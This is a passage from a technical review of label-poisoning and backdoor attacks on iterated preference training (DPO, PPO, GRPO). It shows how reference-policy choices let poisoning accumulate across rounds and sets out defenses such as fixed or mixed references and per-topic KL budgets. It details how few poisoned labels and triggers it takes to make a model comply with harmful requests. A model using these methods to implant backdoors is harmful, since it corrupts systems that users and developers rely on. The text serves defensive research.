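Rad and colleagues reach the same conclusion for rewards that a checker marks as right or wrong. Let J be the rate at which the checker accepts correct answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. In their model of GRPO, the policy improves if J is positive, stays the same if J is zero and gets worse if J is negative. Noise that leaves J positive mainly slows training. If a share f of the verdicts are flipped at random, J is 1 − 2f, so flipping a quarter of them gives J = 0.5, and training takes roughly twice as many steps as without noise. They also used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python, adding artificial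 noise. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

Their result concerns noise that affects all answers of a kind equally. An attacker can instead reverse the sign of the reward gap on particular inputs while barely changing the average. In the earlier example, 1,000 random flips among 10,000 pairs left a reward gap of 1.4, while the same number concentrated on a single topic left a gap of −2 there. After four rounds with a moving reference, the accumulated gap is 5.6 in the right direction with random flips, and 8 in the wrong direction on the attacked topic. With a trigger, the attacker needs even fewer flips to reverse the sign, because few honest labels oppose them.

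Contested opinions are more exposed than behaviors that honest labelers clearly reject, because an attacker needs very few labels to create a majority on a close question. If honest labelers split evenly between A and B, flipping 5% of all labels toward A gives it 55%. At β = 0.1, that is a tilt of 2 nats, as in the running example. With a fixed reference, a policy that initially gave A and B equally often would settle at 88% for A. With a moving reference, it would reach 98% after two rounds and 99.97% after four.

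When honest labels penalize a behavior more than poisoning rewards it, the behavior becomes rarer with each round. Suppose honest labels give the behavior that starts at 0.1% a reward of −0.3 relative to other responses, and poisoning adds 0.2. The net reward is −0.1, so each round at β = 0.1 lowers the behavior's log-odds by 1. After four rounds its probability is about 0.002%, roughly 3,000 times the six in a billion it would have reached in a clean run, but still very low. The bound on the ratio between poisoned and clean policies loosens with every round, but whether users encounter the behavior depends on the sign of the net reward.

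Errors that change direction from round to round matter less over time. *StaQ* (Davey, Shilova and colleagues, 2025) studies reinforcement learning with a KL penalty toward the previous policy. The policy then depends on a weighted sum of all past value estimates, so errors in those estimates can cancel. Suppose a constant signal adds 2 nats per round while independent errors add or subtract 2 at random. After 25 rounds, the signal has contributed 50 nats and the errors typically about 10. However, *Geometric Value Iteration* (2021) stresses that errors cancel only under particular conditions, such as when their expected value is zero given everything that came before. An attacker who pursues one goal deliberately violates that condition.

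Training on unpoisoned data can violate it as well. Shen and colleagues found that repeating DPO on such data worsened its known tendency to produce ever longer responses. A modest preference for length in every round is enough to cause this.

The rule that only the sign matters applies to training on comparisons, and other training loops can behave differently. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, Wei and Zhang (2025) analyze a loop in which a developer shows users several outputs, keeps the ones they choose and trains the next model to imitate those. If a share φ of the users is malicious, the next model is a mixture in which honest choices have weight 1 − φ and malicious choices have weight φ. Wei and Zhang prove that the model keeps improving for honest users if the two groups' exponentiated rewards are positively correlated over the model's current outputs.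 If the correlation is negative, they cannot guarantee convergence to what honest users want.

Consider their update rule in the limiting case where 10% of users choose outputs with a certain behavior whenever one appears, and the developer shows enough outputs that one always does. If honest users never choose the behavior, it settles at 10% of the model's output. If they are indifferent to it, it reaches 34% after four rounds and keeps rising. Training by imitation therefore gives a malicious minority a lasting share of the output, whereas training on a single reward fitted to all the labels lets the majority decide each comparison.

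### Undoing the drift

Because the net tilts add, later honest labels can cancel the tilt from earlier false ones. Suppose the attacker leaves after the fourth round, with the behavior at 75%, and honest labelers now give it a reward of −0.2. Four more rounds at β = 0.1 bring it back to 0.1%. The developer needs several rounds because a moving reference carries the whole accumulated tilt, while with a fixed reference one clean round is enough, since its optimum doesn't depend on earlier rounds.

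In practice, the honest labelers must also notice the behavior. They probably will if it appears on ordinary prompts, because at 75% it would be hard to miss. If it appears only with a trigger, they may never see it, and then no labels count against it. Honest training on other prompts might still weaken the triggered behavior by chance, but the net-signal argument does not guarantee it.

Recovery is harder when the attack has removed a behavior. Suppose the original model adds a safety warning to 5% of its answers, and poisoning lowers the log-odds of a warning by 2 nats per round. After four rounds, only about one answer in 57,000 includes a warning. A sample of 10,000 answers would contain no warnings 84% of the time, so labelers would usually have no warning to reward. Shu and colleagues point out that repeated training can amplify a response with a small initial probability but can't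 create one with zero probability. In a limited sample, a very small probability has much the same effect as zero.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues prove that, if training stays within their strict tolerance, moving the reference largely prevents such losses. On most prompts, every policy along the way gives the best responses, meaning those with the highest reward in training, at least half as often as the original model does. But if the reward is poisoned, the theorem protects the responses the attacker favors and gives no guarantee for the ones honest people would have preferred.

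### The policy chooses what people compare

So far the labels have affected later rounds only through the reference. Even when the reference is fixed, they can also affect later rounds through the training data. In many forms of repeated training, the current policy generates the responses that people or reward models compare in the next round. Fu and Xue collect their data this way, as do Shen and colleagues.

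This makes a large difference for a rare behavior. The model can learn about the behavior from a comparison only if one response shows it and the other does not. If the policy draws both responses independently, a behavior with probability q appears in exactly one of them with probability 2q(1 − q). Among 10,000 pairs sampled from the original model, about 20 would show the behavior in only one response. Once the behavior reaches 0.73%, about 146 would. With a moving reference, this rises to about 980 pairs in the next round and 4,100 in the one after.

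An attacker who can only vote on the responses that appear starts with those 20 pairs. One successful round provides seven times as many, and more pairs may allow a larger error in the reward. A fixed reference caps the result for any given corruption range Δ, but it doesn't keep Δ from growing, so the 0.73% cap in the table holds only while Δ is constant. If the extra pairs let the attacker double Δ to 0.4, the cap rises to 5.2%, the same level that a moving reference allows after two rounds at the original Δ.

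Shu and colleagues prove a general version of the sampling effect, which they present as a benefit. If the desired responses have a clear reward advantage and a nonzero starting probability, drawing samples in batches from successively trained policies is more likely to produce at least one than drawing the same number from the original model. The same mathematics applies whether the desired response is a correct proof or something an attacker wants. For a behavior that starts at 0.1%, 1,000 samples from the original model have a 63% chance of containing an example. If the developer instead draws 250 samples before each of four rounds, from policies at 0.1%, 0.73%, 5.2% and 29%, an example is almost certain to appear.

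Shen and colleagues show how much the source of the responses can matter, even without new human labels. They trained a model on 60,000 pairs from an existing dataset, with an automatic ranker choosing the better response, then repeated the training with the same prompts and ranker but with responses the model itself had written. The average length of the trained model's answers on a standard test rose from 1,623 to 2,198 characters, and its win rate against a baseline rose from 16.4% to 25.2%. The higher win rate gives developers a good reason to keep sampling from the current policy.

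More examples help honest labelers too. When a behavior appears in hundreds of pairs, people who dislike it get hundreds of chances to vote against it, and on ordinary prompts they may well outvote the attacker. The sampling effect helps an attacker most where honest labels are scarce, as they are on prompts with a trigger. A developer can prevent this effect by comparing only responses from a fixed dataset or from other models, but would lose the improvement that Shen and colleagues measured. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) updates the reference slowly during training, and *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) uses a penalty that combines the original and previous policies. Both methods change how tilts accumulate, but the current policy still determines which responses are compared.

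## Evidence from repeated training

When the reference policy is updated between rounds, the formula for the exact optimum implies that the effects of poisoning can add up from round to round. Real training rounds stop short of the optimum and use a limited number of labels, so the effects could build up more slowly than the formula predicts, or honest labels could undo them sooner. Few experiments are relevant to this question, and most of them study random noise or ordinary reward errors rather than an attacker.

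### Three rounds with random flips

Fu and Xue ran three rounds of DPO on Llama 3.2 3B at β = 0.1, starting from a version they had fine-tuned on 10,000 good answers. The first round used 12,000 human comparisons of helpfulness. For later rounds, the current policy generated new responses, and UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, chose the better response in each pair. Fu and Xue then swapped the preferred and rejected responses in each pair with a set probability.

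In the standard version, each round's policy became the reference for the next round. In a second version, the next reference was a *merged* model, a weighted average of the parameters of all the policies so far. GPT-4.1-nano compared each policy's answers with those of the original supervised model, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement. The table gives the win rates in percent. The first round is the same in both versions because both start with the supervised model as the reference.

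| Labels flipped | Round 1 | Round 2, moving | Round 3, moving | Round 2, merged | Round 3, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 | 66.1 | 70.8 |
| 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 | 62.9 | 68.4 |
| 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 | 57.4 | 58.9 |
| 50% | 50.6 | 50.1 | 49.0 | 51.3 | 50.1 |
| 70% | 49.2 | 46.7 | 42.8 | 48.5 | 46.4 |

If only the net signal matters, the policy should improve when fewer than half of the labels are wrong, stay the same at half, and get worse beyond that. With a moving reference, the rows for 0%, 50% and 70% wrong labels fit this well. Measuring after only one round can miss most of the decline. At 70%, the policy was less than a point below its starting level after the first round and seven points below after the third.

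The rows for 10% and 30% fit less well, because the win rate fell in the third round even though correct labels still far outnumbered flipped ones. Both falls were about 2 points, which chance could easily produce with 1,000 test prompts. At 10%, however, other measures fell more clearly. The win rate on prompts from a different dataset dropped from 57.4% to 51.1%, and UltraRM's average score for the policy's answers dropped from 0.621 to 0.589. UltraRM had also chosen the labels before the flips, so the policy was getting worse as measured by the same reward model that defined the correct labels.

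The net-signal condition concerns the odds between responses that someone has compared. It doesn't cover how a neural network generalizes from noisy preferences to other text, and that generalization may well have caused the third-round decline.

Subtracting each row from the row without flips gives the drop in win rate due to the noise. With a moving reference, flipping 30% of the labels lowers the win rate by 5.2 points after one round, 6.6 after two and 10.7 after three. Flipping 70% lowers it by 9.0, 15.3 and 21.1 points. The drop grows with each round, as expected if the effect of the noise accumulates, but we can't confirm from these figures that each round adds the same tilt, because they are win rates rather than log-odds.

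Fu and Xue conclude that merging reduces the accumulation of errors, but most of the gain looks like a general improvement in training rather than specific protection against bad labels. Merging raised the third-round win rate at every noise level, including by 6.9 points without any flips. Noise reduced that win rate less with merging only at 10% flips, where the drop was 2.4 points instead of 4.2. The drop was larger with merging at 30% (11.9 points, against 10.7 without) and at 70% (24.4 against 21.1).

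The flips were random, so these results don't cover an attacker who concentrates flips on one topic. Fu and Xue didn't test a fixed reference, so we can't tell from their results how much of the decline comes from moving the reference. The responses in the training data also changed every round, and that alone could have lowered the win rate.

### Recovery from an earlier bad reward

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, compared restarting from the original model with continuing from the latest policy. They studied overoptimization, in which a policy's score on a learned reward model keeps rising while its true quality falls.

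The researchers trained a 410-million-parameter policy for four rounds of PPO. In each round, the current policy answered 1,000 prompts twice, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model chose the better answer in place of a human labeler. The researchers trained a much smaller reward model on these choices and trained the policy against it. They treated the larger model's scores as the truth, so they could see when the policy was exploiting an error in the smaller model.

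The most robust procedure restarted the policy from the original supervised model in every round and trained the reward model on the pooled labels from all rounds so far. In the first round, the true score collapsed and became negative once the policy was more than about 200 nats from the original. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at those distances. The gains shrank after the third round, and a little overoptimization remained at the end.

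Continuing from the latest policy worked much worse. Divergence from earlier rounds carried over, so each round began at a large KL divergence from the original model. The policy overoptimized in the first two rounds, and its average true score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. When the researchers restarted from the original model but chose the reward model's labels in the same way, the policy improved every round. They also tried starting partway between the previous round's starting and final policies, which helped on average but did not fix the worst runs.

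These results matter for poisoning because training responds to a reward error in the same way whether an attacker or a shortage of data caused it. The failure to recover is especially relevant because the new labels were honest in every round and concerned the policy's latest responses, so by the net-signal argument they should have canceled the earlier mistakes. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of entropy. After long training the policy gives few distinct responses, so PPO may never get to reinforce better alternatives, like the safety warning that had almost vanished in the earlier example.

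The experiment provides much less evidence about the KL penalty. At β = 0.0001, a divergence of 200 nats reduces the reward by only 0.02, so the penalty hardly restrained the policy in any version. Restarting kept the policy closer to the original, but Wolf and colleagues measured the KL penalty from the policy that began each round, so changing the starting point also changed the reference. Their comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the starting point from that of the reference.

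There is a theoretical reason to think that β matters over many rounds. In *performative prediction*, the study of models whose use changes the data they later learn from, a theorem gives conditions under which repeated retraining settles on a stable model. One condition is that a small change in the model causes only a small change in the new data. Wolf and colleagues point out that RLHF generally violates this condition, because a slightly different reward model can lead PPO to a very different policy. A larger β helps to meet it by making the optimal policy less sensitive to changes in the reward, but β = 0.0001 has almost no such effect.

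Nobody attacked the labels in this study, and poisoning would differ from an ordinary reward error. When a policy exploits an ordinary error, honest labelers see the bad responses and vote against them, but an attacker can keep voting for them.

Pooling labels across rounds, which worked best here, could also preserve an attack. Suppose an attacker flips 5% of the labels in the first round and then leaves. After four rounds of equal size, the flips make up only 1.25% of the pool. But if all the comparisons with a certain trigger came from the attacker in the first round, the attacker's labels are still the only ones for that trigger in the fourth. A reward model trained only on the newest labels would not be trained on them after the first round.

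### Poison that enters through the reference

In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson and colleagues study an attacker who can poison both the data used to produce the reference policy and the preference data used afterward. They planted the same trigger in each stage so that the model would comply with harmful requests when the trigger appeared. They tested Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using β = 0.1 for DPO and β = 0.3 for PPO.

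Supervised fine-tuning used 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of those refusal examples (2%) was enough to produce an attack success rate above 90% at the end of that stage. The supervised model then became both the reference policy and the starting point for preference training.

The table gives the attack success rate on Qwen3 1.7B after DPO.

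| Refusal examples poisoned | DPO pairs poisoned | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| up to 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0% | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

In the first row, clean DPO completely suppressed the behavior, although the reference showed it on most triggered prompts when the attacker had poisoned 2% of the refusals. This is better than the KL penalty alone would suggest, since a penalty toward a poisoned reference favors keeping the poisoned behavior. Lowering a behavior from 90% to 1% takes a log-odds shift of 6.8 nats, which at the exact optimum for β = 0.1 requires a reward disadvantage of 0.68. The honest comparisons did not contain the trigger, so the preference for harmless answers must have generalized from ordinary prompts to triggered ones.

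The percentages in the second and third rows refer to different datasets, although the paper treats the rows as a fair comparison because each adds up to 1.5%. If the team used about 42,500 preference pairs, as Pathmanathan and colleagues did with harmlessness comparisons, poisoning 1.5% of them takes about 640 pairs. The split attack takes about 23 refusals and 425 pairs, or about 450 examples. The split attack was slightly more successful and, by this estimate, used fewer poisoned examples. The last row, which the paper describes as a larger total budget, amounts to only about 300 examples.

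This fits the idea that a poisoned reference makes later poisoning easier. A few poisoned examples in the first stage make the behavior more probable at the start of the second stage, which then has to raise that probability less. Clean DPO hides the initial increase, so the first attack can look harmless when tested after clean training.

Under PPO, the attack depended even more on poisoning both stages. Poisoning 5% of the reward model's preference data had almost no effect on its own, and the same was true of poisoning 2% of the refusals when the reward model was clean. Together, the two attacks restored the behavior in the larger models, probably because poisoning the refusals makes the behavior common enough for PPO to sample and reinforce. The exception was Qwen3 1.7B, which resisted the combined attack even when 10% of the preference data were poisoned.

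Drift should add up only when the stages push the model in the same direction. Sanderson and colleagues tested this indirectly by giving the supervised and DPO stages different triggers, as if separate attackers had chosen them. They scored Llama's answers to harmful requests with a clean reward model, where a lower score means a more harmful answer. After poisoned DPO, answers averaged 1.14 without a trigger, 0.44 with the supervised stage's trigger and −5.23 with the DPO trigger. Using both triggers at once gave much the same result as the DPO trigger alone, so the earlier attack contributed little when the later one promoted a different trigger.

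They also ran all three stages in order, using the DPO model as the reference for PPO, which is the closest the study comes to a moving reference. In every run, the attacker poisoned 5% of the preference data in the last stage. When the supervised stage was poisoned but DPO was clean, this later reward poisoning did not revive the behavior. When DPO was poisoned, the behavior persisted through PPO, whether or not the supervised stage had also been poisoned.

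This is encouraging for developers who can guarantee at least one clean stage. It is less reassuring about long sequences of similar rounds, because Sanderson and colleagues used each training method only once, each with a different data source. They also always started training from the reference, so the poison could have survived because of the KL penalty, the starting parameters, or both. Starting PPO from the poisoned model while penalizing the policy's distance from a clean one would help distinguish these explanations.

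### Chosen flips in a retraining loop

Wei and Zhang tested what happens when someone chooses the flips and the developer retrains many times. They used image generators trained without a KL penalty. In each round, a model produced 50,000 images, simulated users selected 25,000 of them, and the next model learned to imitate the selection.

The images came from ten classes, which the honest users ranked with rewards from 10 for airplanes down to 1 for the last class. A model that produced every class equally often would average 5.5. The attacker could flip 20% of the comparisons, either at random or by using optimization to search for the most damaging ones. The attacker repeated the optimization every round because the model had changed. The optimization also penalized flips that would make the corrupted reward differ greatly from the honest one, to make the attack harder to notice.

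With honest selection, the model produced more and more airplanes. Random flips slowed this, and the results varied a lot between runs, but the model still produced a reasonable share of the two favorite classes. With chosen flips, the average reward fell round after round, until the model mostly produced the three classes that users liked least.

After one round, honest selection raised the average reward to 6.36. Five versions of the chosen attack gave averages between 5.47 and 5.65, close to the 5.5 of an evenly balanced model. The attack had done little more than cancel the improvement, and a developer testing at that point would have found a model that had barely changed, because most of the damage came from repeated training.

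Wei and Zhang also mixed real images into each round's training data, which resembles a fixed reference because it pulls every round toward the same distribution. Let λ be the weight of synthetic data relative to real data. They prove that the possible loss to honest users, compared with the real data, levels off as the rounds continue, at a limit proportional to 1 + λ. This factor is 2 if half of the training data are real and 10 if only a tenth are. (The limit also depends on the share of malicious users and on how strongly their preferences conflict with those of honest ones.)

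In the experiment, adding real images brought the mix of classes closer to the original dataset but not to what users preferred, so Wei and Zhang consider real data an inadequate defense. Real data did limit drift from the original model, as a fixed reference should, but like a KL penalty toward that model, it also limited legitimate improvement.

Later work suggests that such loops can go wrong without an attacker. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) studies several models that retrain on shared data. According to *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026), that study shows that interactions between the models can weaken or even reverse the effect of honest selection. The second paper adds a feedback loop in which a model's outputs gradually change its users' preferences. If people grew used to a behavior that an attacker had made common, honest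 labels would no longer counteract it, and the net signal could change sign without further poisoning.

### Unreliable labels at different values of β

None of these experiments varied β. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) varied it over several rounds of DPO in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, using labels that were unreliable but not malicious.

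In one experiment, a small language model supervised a larger one. The small model wrote the example answers for supervised fine-tuning, and a classifier built on the same small model compared the larger model's responses. The small model's errors were mostly systematic, since a weak model tends to fail at the same kinds of reasoning. Systematic errors resemble an attack more closely than random label flips because they can push in the same direction every round.

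The researchers trained with comparisons that came entirely from the small model, entirely from an evaluator with access to the correct answers, or half from each. With perfect comparisons, a smaller β consistently gave a better model. With unreliable comparisons, larger values worked better. A small β made the larger model worse than it had been after supervised fine-tuning, and only a suitably large β improved it.

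This is good evidence that the penalty limits the harm from wrong labels when the errors are systematic. However, the large β that protected the model from bad comparisons also kept it close to a reference that had learned the small model's mistakes, so the model could not correct many of them.

A smaller test with people had similar results. Paid workers had 30 to 60 seconds for each comparison, and the team collected 1,000 comparisons in each of two rounds. DPO with a small β improved quickly at first and then leveled off, while DPO with a large β improved slowly. Ye and colleagues suspect overoptimization, but note that the workers' comparisons were fairly reliable despite the time limit.

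Their preferred alternative uses comparisons to replace bad example answers, then retrains the model from its pretrained version each round. After one round, this moved the model much further from the original supervised model than DPO did but gave better results, so the large KL divergence did not indicate damage. As in Wolf and colleagues' experiment, starting each round from the same early model prevented each new model from inheriting the previous one's errors.

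Ye and colleagues measured overall accuracy and quality, so their results can't show whether β would limit one rare behavior while everything else improved. They also did not compare a fixed reference with a moving one.

### The missing experiment

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to vary the poisoning rate, β and the type of reference together over repeated rounds. Pathmanathan and colleagues varied the poisoning rate and β, but only in one round. Fu and Xue varied the flip rate and compared moving references with merged ones, but at a single β. In the newest work on chosen label flips, Yang and colleagues covered three preference datasets and several attack budgets, but trained once against one reference.

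The gap matters because some attacks look modest after one round. Hilel and colleagues trained a model with DPO on 2,000 pairs of user feedback, 10% of them poisoned, and the attacker's content then appeared in about 5% of open-ended answers. If two further rounds with a moving reference each added 2 nats to the log-odds of that content appearing, the rate would rise to 28% and then 74%. If honest users voted against the content whenever they saw it, the rate might fall instead. A one-round experiment can't show which would happen in a service that keeps training on user feedback.

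Wolf and colleagues always changed the reference and the starting point together, as did Sanderson and colleagues, so a useful experiment would need to vary them separately. Three poisoning rates, three values of β, two kinds of reference and two starting points would give 36 configurations. The researchers would measure the log-odds of the poisoned behavior and the KL divergence from the original model after every round.

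If the comparisons stay the same and training gets close to the optimum, the theory predicts that the log-odds will level off after the first round with a fixed reference and keep rising by equal steps with a moving one. The steps should be five times as large at β = 0.1 as at β = 0.5. If the log-odds also kept rising with a fixed reference, the likely cause would be the new responses the policy writes for each round. Repeating the runs with a fixed set of responses would test this.

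The computation would be manageable for a small model. Wolf and colleagues needed about 35 hours on one A100 GPU to run four rounds with their 410-million-parameter policy, and another 18 hours to evaluate it. At that rate, 36 configurations would take about 1,900 hours for one random seed. However, a model that small might not be suitable for testing PPO, because the combined attack that worked on larger models failed on Qwen3 1.7B. DPO would be better for a first test, since even the smallest model in Sanderson and colleagues' study was vulnerable under DPO.

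## Ways to keep a limit across rounds, and their costs

Developers who retrain on human feedback have to choose a reference policy without that experiment. The formula for the exact optimum at least shows how far a constant error could build up under each choice. The totals below are derived from that formula, not taken from published results, and assume that in every round poisoning adds an error with the same range Δ and favors the same responses.

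### How much tilt each design permits

With a fixed reference, the total tilt from poisoning stays at or below Δ/β. With a moving reference, it can reach TΔ/β after T rounds. A mixed penalty falls between the two. Suppose developers give a share w of the penalty to divergence from the original model π_0 and the rest to divergence from the previous policy. The optimum of round t is then

π_t(y|x) ∝ π_0(y|x)^w π_{t−1}(y|x)^(1−w) exp(r_t(x,y)/β).

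(This w is 1 − α in the notation of Chen and colleagues.) Each round keeps a share 1 − w of the tilt built up so far and adds at most Δ/β, so the total can't exceed

(Δ/β) × (1 + (1 − w) + (1 − w)² + …) = Δ/(wβ).

In the running example, a behavior starts at 0.1%, Δ is 0.2 and β is 0.1. With w = 0.5, the tilt approaches 4 nats and the behavior levels off at about 5.2%. With w = 0.1, the tilt approaches 20 nats and the behavior rises to nearly 100%.

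If the reward stays the same, the mixed penalty eventually leads to the same policy as a fixed reference with the smaller coefficient wβ. It therefore caps drift no more tightly than that fixed reference, but the policy approaches the cap gradually, which gives developers time to notice a problem. The mixed penalty is easy to implement in DPO, because the reference's log-probability can be a weighted average of the two models' log-probabilities. Huang, Zhan and colleagues describe an iterative version of χPO with one coefficient for regularization and a separate step size for moving from the current policy. That algorithm learns its preference model once, from a fixed dataset, so it doesn't take in new false labels each round.

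Another option is to move the reference and increase β. If β doubles every round, the total is at most

(Δ/β) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 2Δ/β,

where β is the first round's value. The increase has to be fast enough. If β rises by equal steps, from 0.1 to 0.2 to 0.3 and so on, the sum becomes 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which has no limit, and the behavior in the running example passes 50% in round 18.

Updating the reference slowly doesn't limit total drift either. Suppose that after each round the reference moves a tenth of the way toward the new policy, measured in log-probabilities. The reference then gains a tenth of Δ/β per round, and the policy stays Δ/β ahead of it. The behavior still passes 50%, but in round 26 instead of round 4.

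For merged references, like those of Fu and Xue, the result depends on how much weight the original model keeps. If its share is always at least w, the total is at most Δ/(wβ), as with the mixed penalty. If every policy so far, including the original, has equal weight, the original's share shrinks each round and the total grows as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …. Fu and Xue use learned weights guided by preferences, so false labels might also reduce the original's share.

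The table gives the behavior's highest probability in the running example.

| Design | Largest total tilt after T rounds | After 4 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference | Δ/β | 0.73% | 0.73% |
| Half original, half previous policy | below 2Δ/β | 4.1% | 5.2% |
| Moving reference, β doubles each round | below 2Δ/β | 4.1% | 5.2% |
| Reference moves a tenth of the way | (1 + 0.1(T − 1))Δ/β | 1.3% | 25% |
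| Equal merge of all policies so far | (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T)Δ/β | 6.1% | 57% |
| Moving reference | TΔ/β | 75% | over 99.9% |

The rows for slow updates and merging are approximate for neural networks, because developers average the models' parameters and not their log-probabilities.

Mixing the penalty equally and doubling β give the same figures while the attack lasts but differ once it stops. Suppose the attacker leaves after four rounds and honest labels are neutral about the behavior. With the mixed penalty, half of the remaining tilt disappears each round, so the behavior falls from 4.1% to 0.65% after one clean round and 0.13% after four. With a doubling β, it stays at 4.1%. The doubling schedule makes the policy hard to poison late in training, but also hard to repair. To remove the tilt in the fifth round, when β is 1.6, honest labelers would have to give the behavior a reward disadvantage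 of 6.

Developers may do better to set β by how much they trust the labels than by the round number. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) describes the KL coefficient as reflecting how much developers believe the source of the preferences, although in practice they usually choose it by trying several values. Under that interpretation, a batch from unknown contributors calls for a larger β than one from trained staff. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets β separately for each preference pair, using probabilities that DPO already computes to estimate how the policy would look under a slightly larger or smaller β. These estimates contain no information about who supplied a label, so the method could loosen the penalty on a false pair as easily as tighten it.

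### A budget measured from the original model

Developers can also let the reference move, and stop training or return to an earlier policy when the divergence from the original model exceeds a budget. In the running example with a moving reference, that divergence is 0.16 nats after two rounds and 1.39 after three, so a budget of 0.5 nats would stop training during the third round. This budget would limit the behavior to about 13% on the prompts where developers enforce it, regardless of β, the number of rounds or the size of the reward error.

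An average over all prompts would hide an attack on one topic, just as it hides a trigger. If an attacker raises the behavior from 0.1% to 75% on one of 100 equally common topics, the average KL rises by 0.046 nats. If each topic had its own budget of 0.5 nats, the 4.6 nats on that topic would be about nine times the limit.

Legitimate training also changes the policy much more on some topics than on others. If a company rewrites its rules for medical questions, the policy may have to diverge from the reference by several nats on those prompts, and a strict KL budget would block the change. Developers would then have to grant an exception, ideally after reading a sample of the new answers.

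Separate KL budgets for each topic don't help against a trigger that appears in a small share of prompts on every topic, because averaging within a topic dilutes the trigger's effect as much as averaging over all prompts. But the preference dataset must contain the trigger, since the attacker had to submit prompts with it to poison the model. Developers could measure divergence from the original model on every prompt in the preference data from all rounds and examine the prompts with the highest values. Grouping the results by contributor as well as by topic would help if one person had supplied most of the prompts with large changes.

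These measurements require sampling new responses to each prompt and computing their probabilities under both models. Reusing recorded responses takes less compute, because the original model's probabilities need computing only once, but it can miss changes in what the policy now writes.

### What a fixed anchor costs in learning

Every limit in the table also applies to honest rewards. Suppose the original model gives a best response one time in six, and developers want a guarantee that the policy's average reward will be within 0.01 of the maximum. Under the convergence rate that Huang, Jiang and colleagues give for exact training, developers using a fixed reference need a β of about 0.0056, at which a corruption range of 0.2 can add 36 nats. With a moving reference and β = 0.1, the same guarantee takes 18 rounds, over which the same corruption can also add 36 nats. The totals match because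 both designs need the same total tilt to learn.

Moving the reference makes learning easier because it avoids an early collapse in the probability of the best response. In the example that Huang, Jiang and colleagues analyze, a penalty toward the base model doesn't prevent this collapse, because it becomes strong only after that probability is close to zero. With repeated resets and a strong penalty, the number of training steps grows no faster than roughly the cube of 1/ε, where ε is the acceptable shortfall in reward, rather than exponentially in 1/√ε. The proof covers policies with fixed features and takes the reward as given, so it doesn't cover false rewards.

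They compare these methods with *best-of-N* sampling, which draws N responses from the original model and returns the one with the highest reward. In their example, best-of-N finds an optimal response within a few draws. It also limits poisoning in a way that no KL penalty does, because it can only return a response that is among the N draws. With N = 16, a behavior the original model shows 0.1% of the time can appear in at most 1.6% of answers, however badly poisoning has distorted the reward and however many rounds have passed. But every answer requires 16 generations, and the method can't teach the model anything it almost never does already. A poisoned reward could also suppress a safety warning by scoring responses without it higher.

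How much reward a fixed reference sacrifices depends on how far the model has to move from it. Sullivan and Koller do not settle how much reward would be lost by limiting language drift, but they expect some tasks to need very little drift. In their experiments, drift appeared on new reasoning tasks where training could not simply elicit the required behavior from the base model. A fixed reference should therefore reduce reward only slightly when preference training mainly selects among answers the model already gives, as with tone or politeness, and more when the model has to learn a new skill.

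This suggests using different references for different rewards. Developers could let the reference move while training on rewards that a program checks, since label flips can't corrupt those rewards. They could then use the resulting model as a fixed reference in every later round of human feedback. They can't do this in a single run that combines both kinds of reward.

Some of the strongest practical evidence for moving the reference comes from preference training. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski et al., 2024) introduces TR-DPO, which updates the reference during a single DPO run. A hard update copies the current policy into the reference after a set number of steps. A soft update mixes some of the current policy's parameters into the reference at every step. On AlpacaEval 2, an instruction-following benchmark, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model trained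 with DPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 18.2%. Soft updates raised this to 27.3% and hard updates to 27.7%.

The team also measured how quality changed with the KL divergence from the original supervised model, using a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model at several values of β. At low divergence, TR-DPO and ordinary DPO performed about equally well. As divergence grew, ordinary DPO got worse sooner, and TR-DPO reached a higher peak quality. The same divergence from the original model can thus reduce quality less if the reference has moved during training. But with soft updates, a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model lost to ordinary DPO more often than it won on both dialogue and summarization. Gorbatovski and colleagues acknowledge that their results rely on GPT-4 as the judge.

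Their explanation for the benefit is also a reason for concern about poisoning. The DPO loss flattens as the policy moves away from the reference, so training may be unable to reverse an early mistake. A hard update returns every log-ratio to zero, where the loss curves more sharply and the policy can change direction more easily. But the update also restores the influence of false labels. At β = 0.1, once the policy has moved 30 nats toward the response that a flipped label favors, that pair's weight in the gradient is only about a tenth of what it was at the start. A hard update restores the full weight. TR-DPO uses the same dataset throughout, so an attacker doesn't need to add new labels.

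The soft updates in TR-DPO are also faster than the name suggests. With the team's usual setting of 0.6, the original model's parameters make up only about 1% of the reference after five steps. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) uses a much slower version, an exponential moving average of the policy's parameters. With the recommended setting, the reference keeps 99% of its old value at each update and updates every ten steps, so the original's share takes about 690 steps to halve.

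When Zhang and Ba trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions with a search engine, replacing the fixed anchor with the moving average raised GRPO's average score on seven datasets from 31.2% to 34.8%. The same change raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of difficult mathematics problems, from 50.8% to 53.9%. They found that training all of the model's parameters without any KL penalty led to collapse, so the moving anchor still helped prevent this.

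Their stability analysis shows why a slow-moving anchor does not cap drift. Under a steady push from the reward, the gap between the policy and its anchor settles at a fixed size. The policy therefore stops moving if the anchor is fixed, but if the anchor follows the policy, both can keep moving indefinitely.

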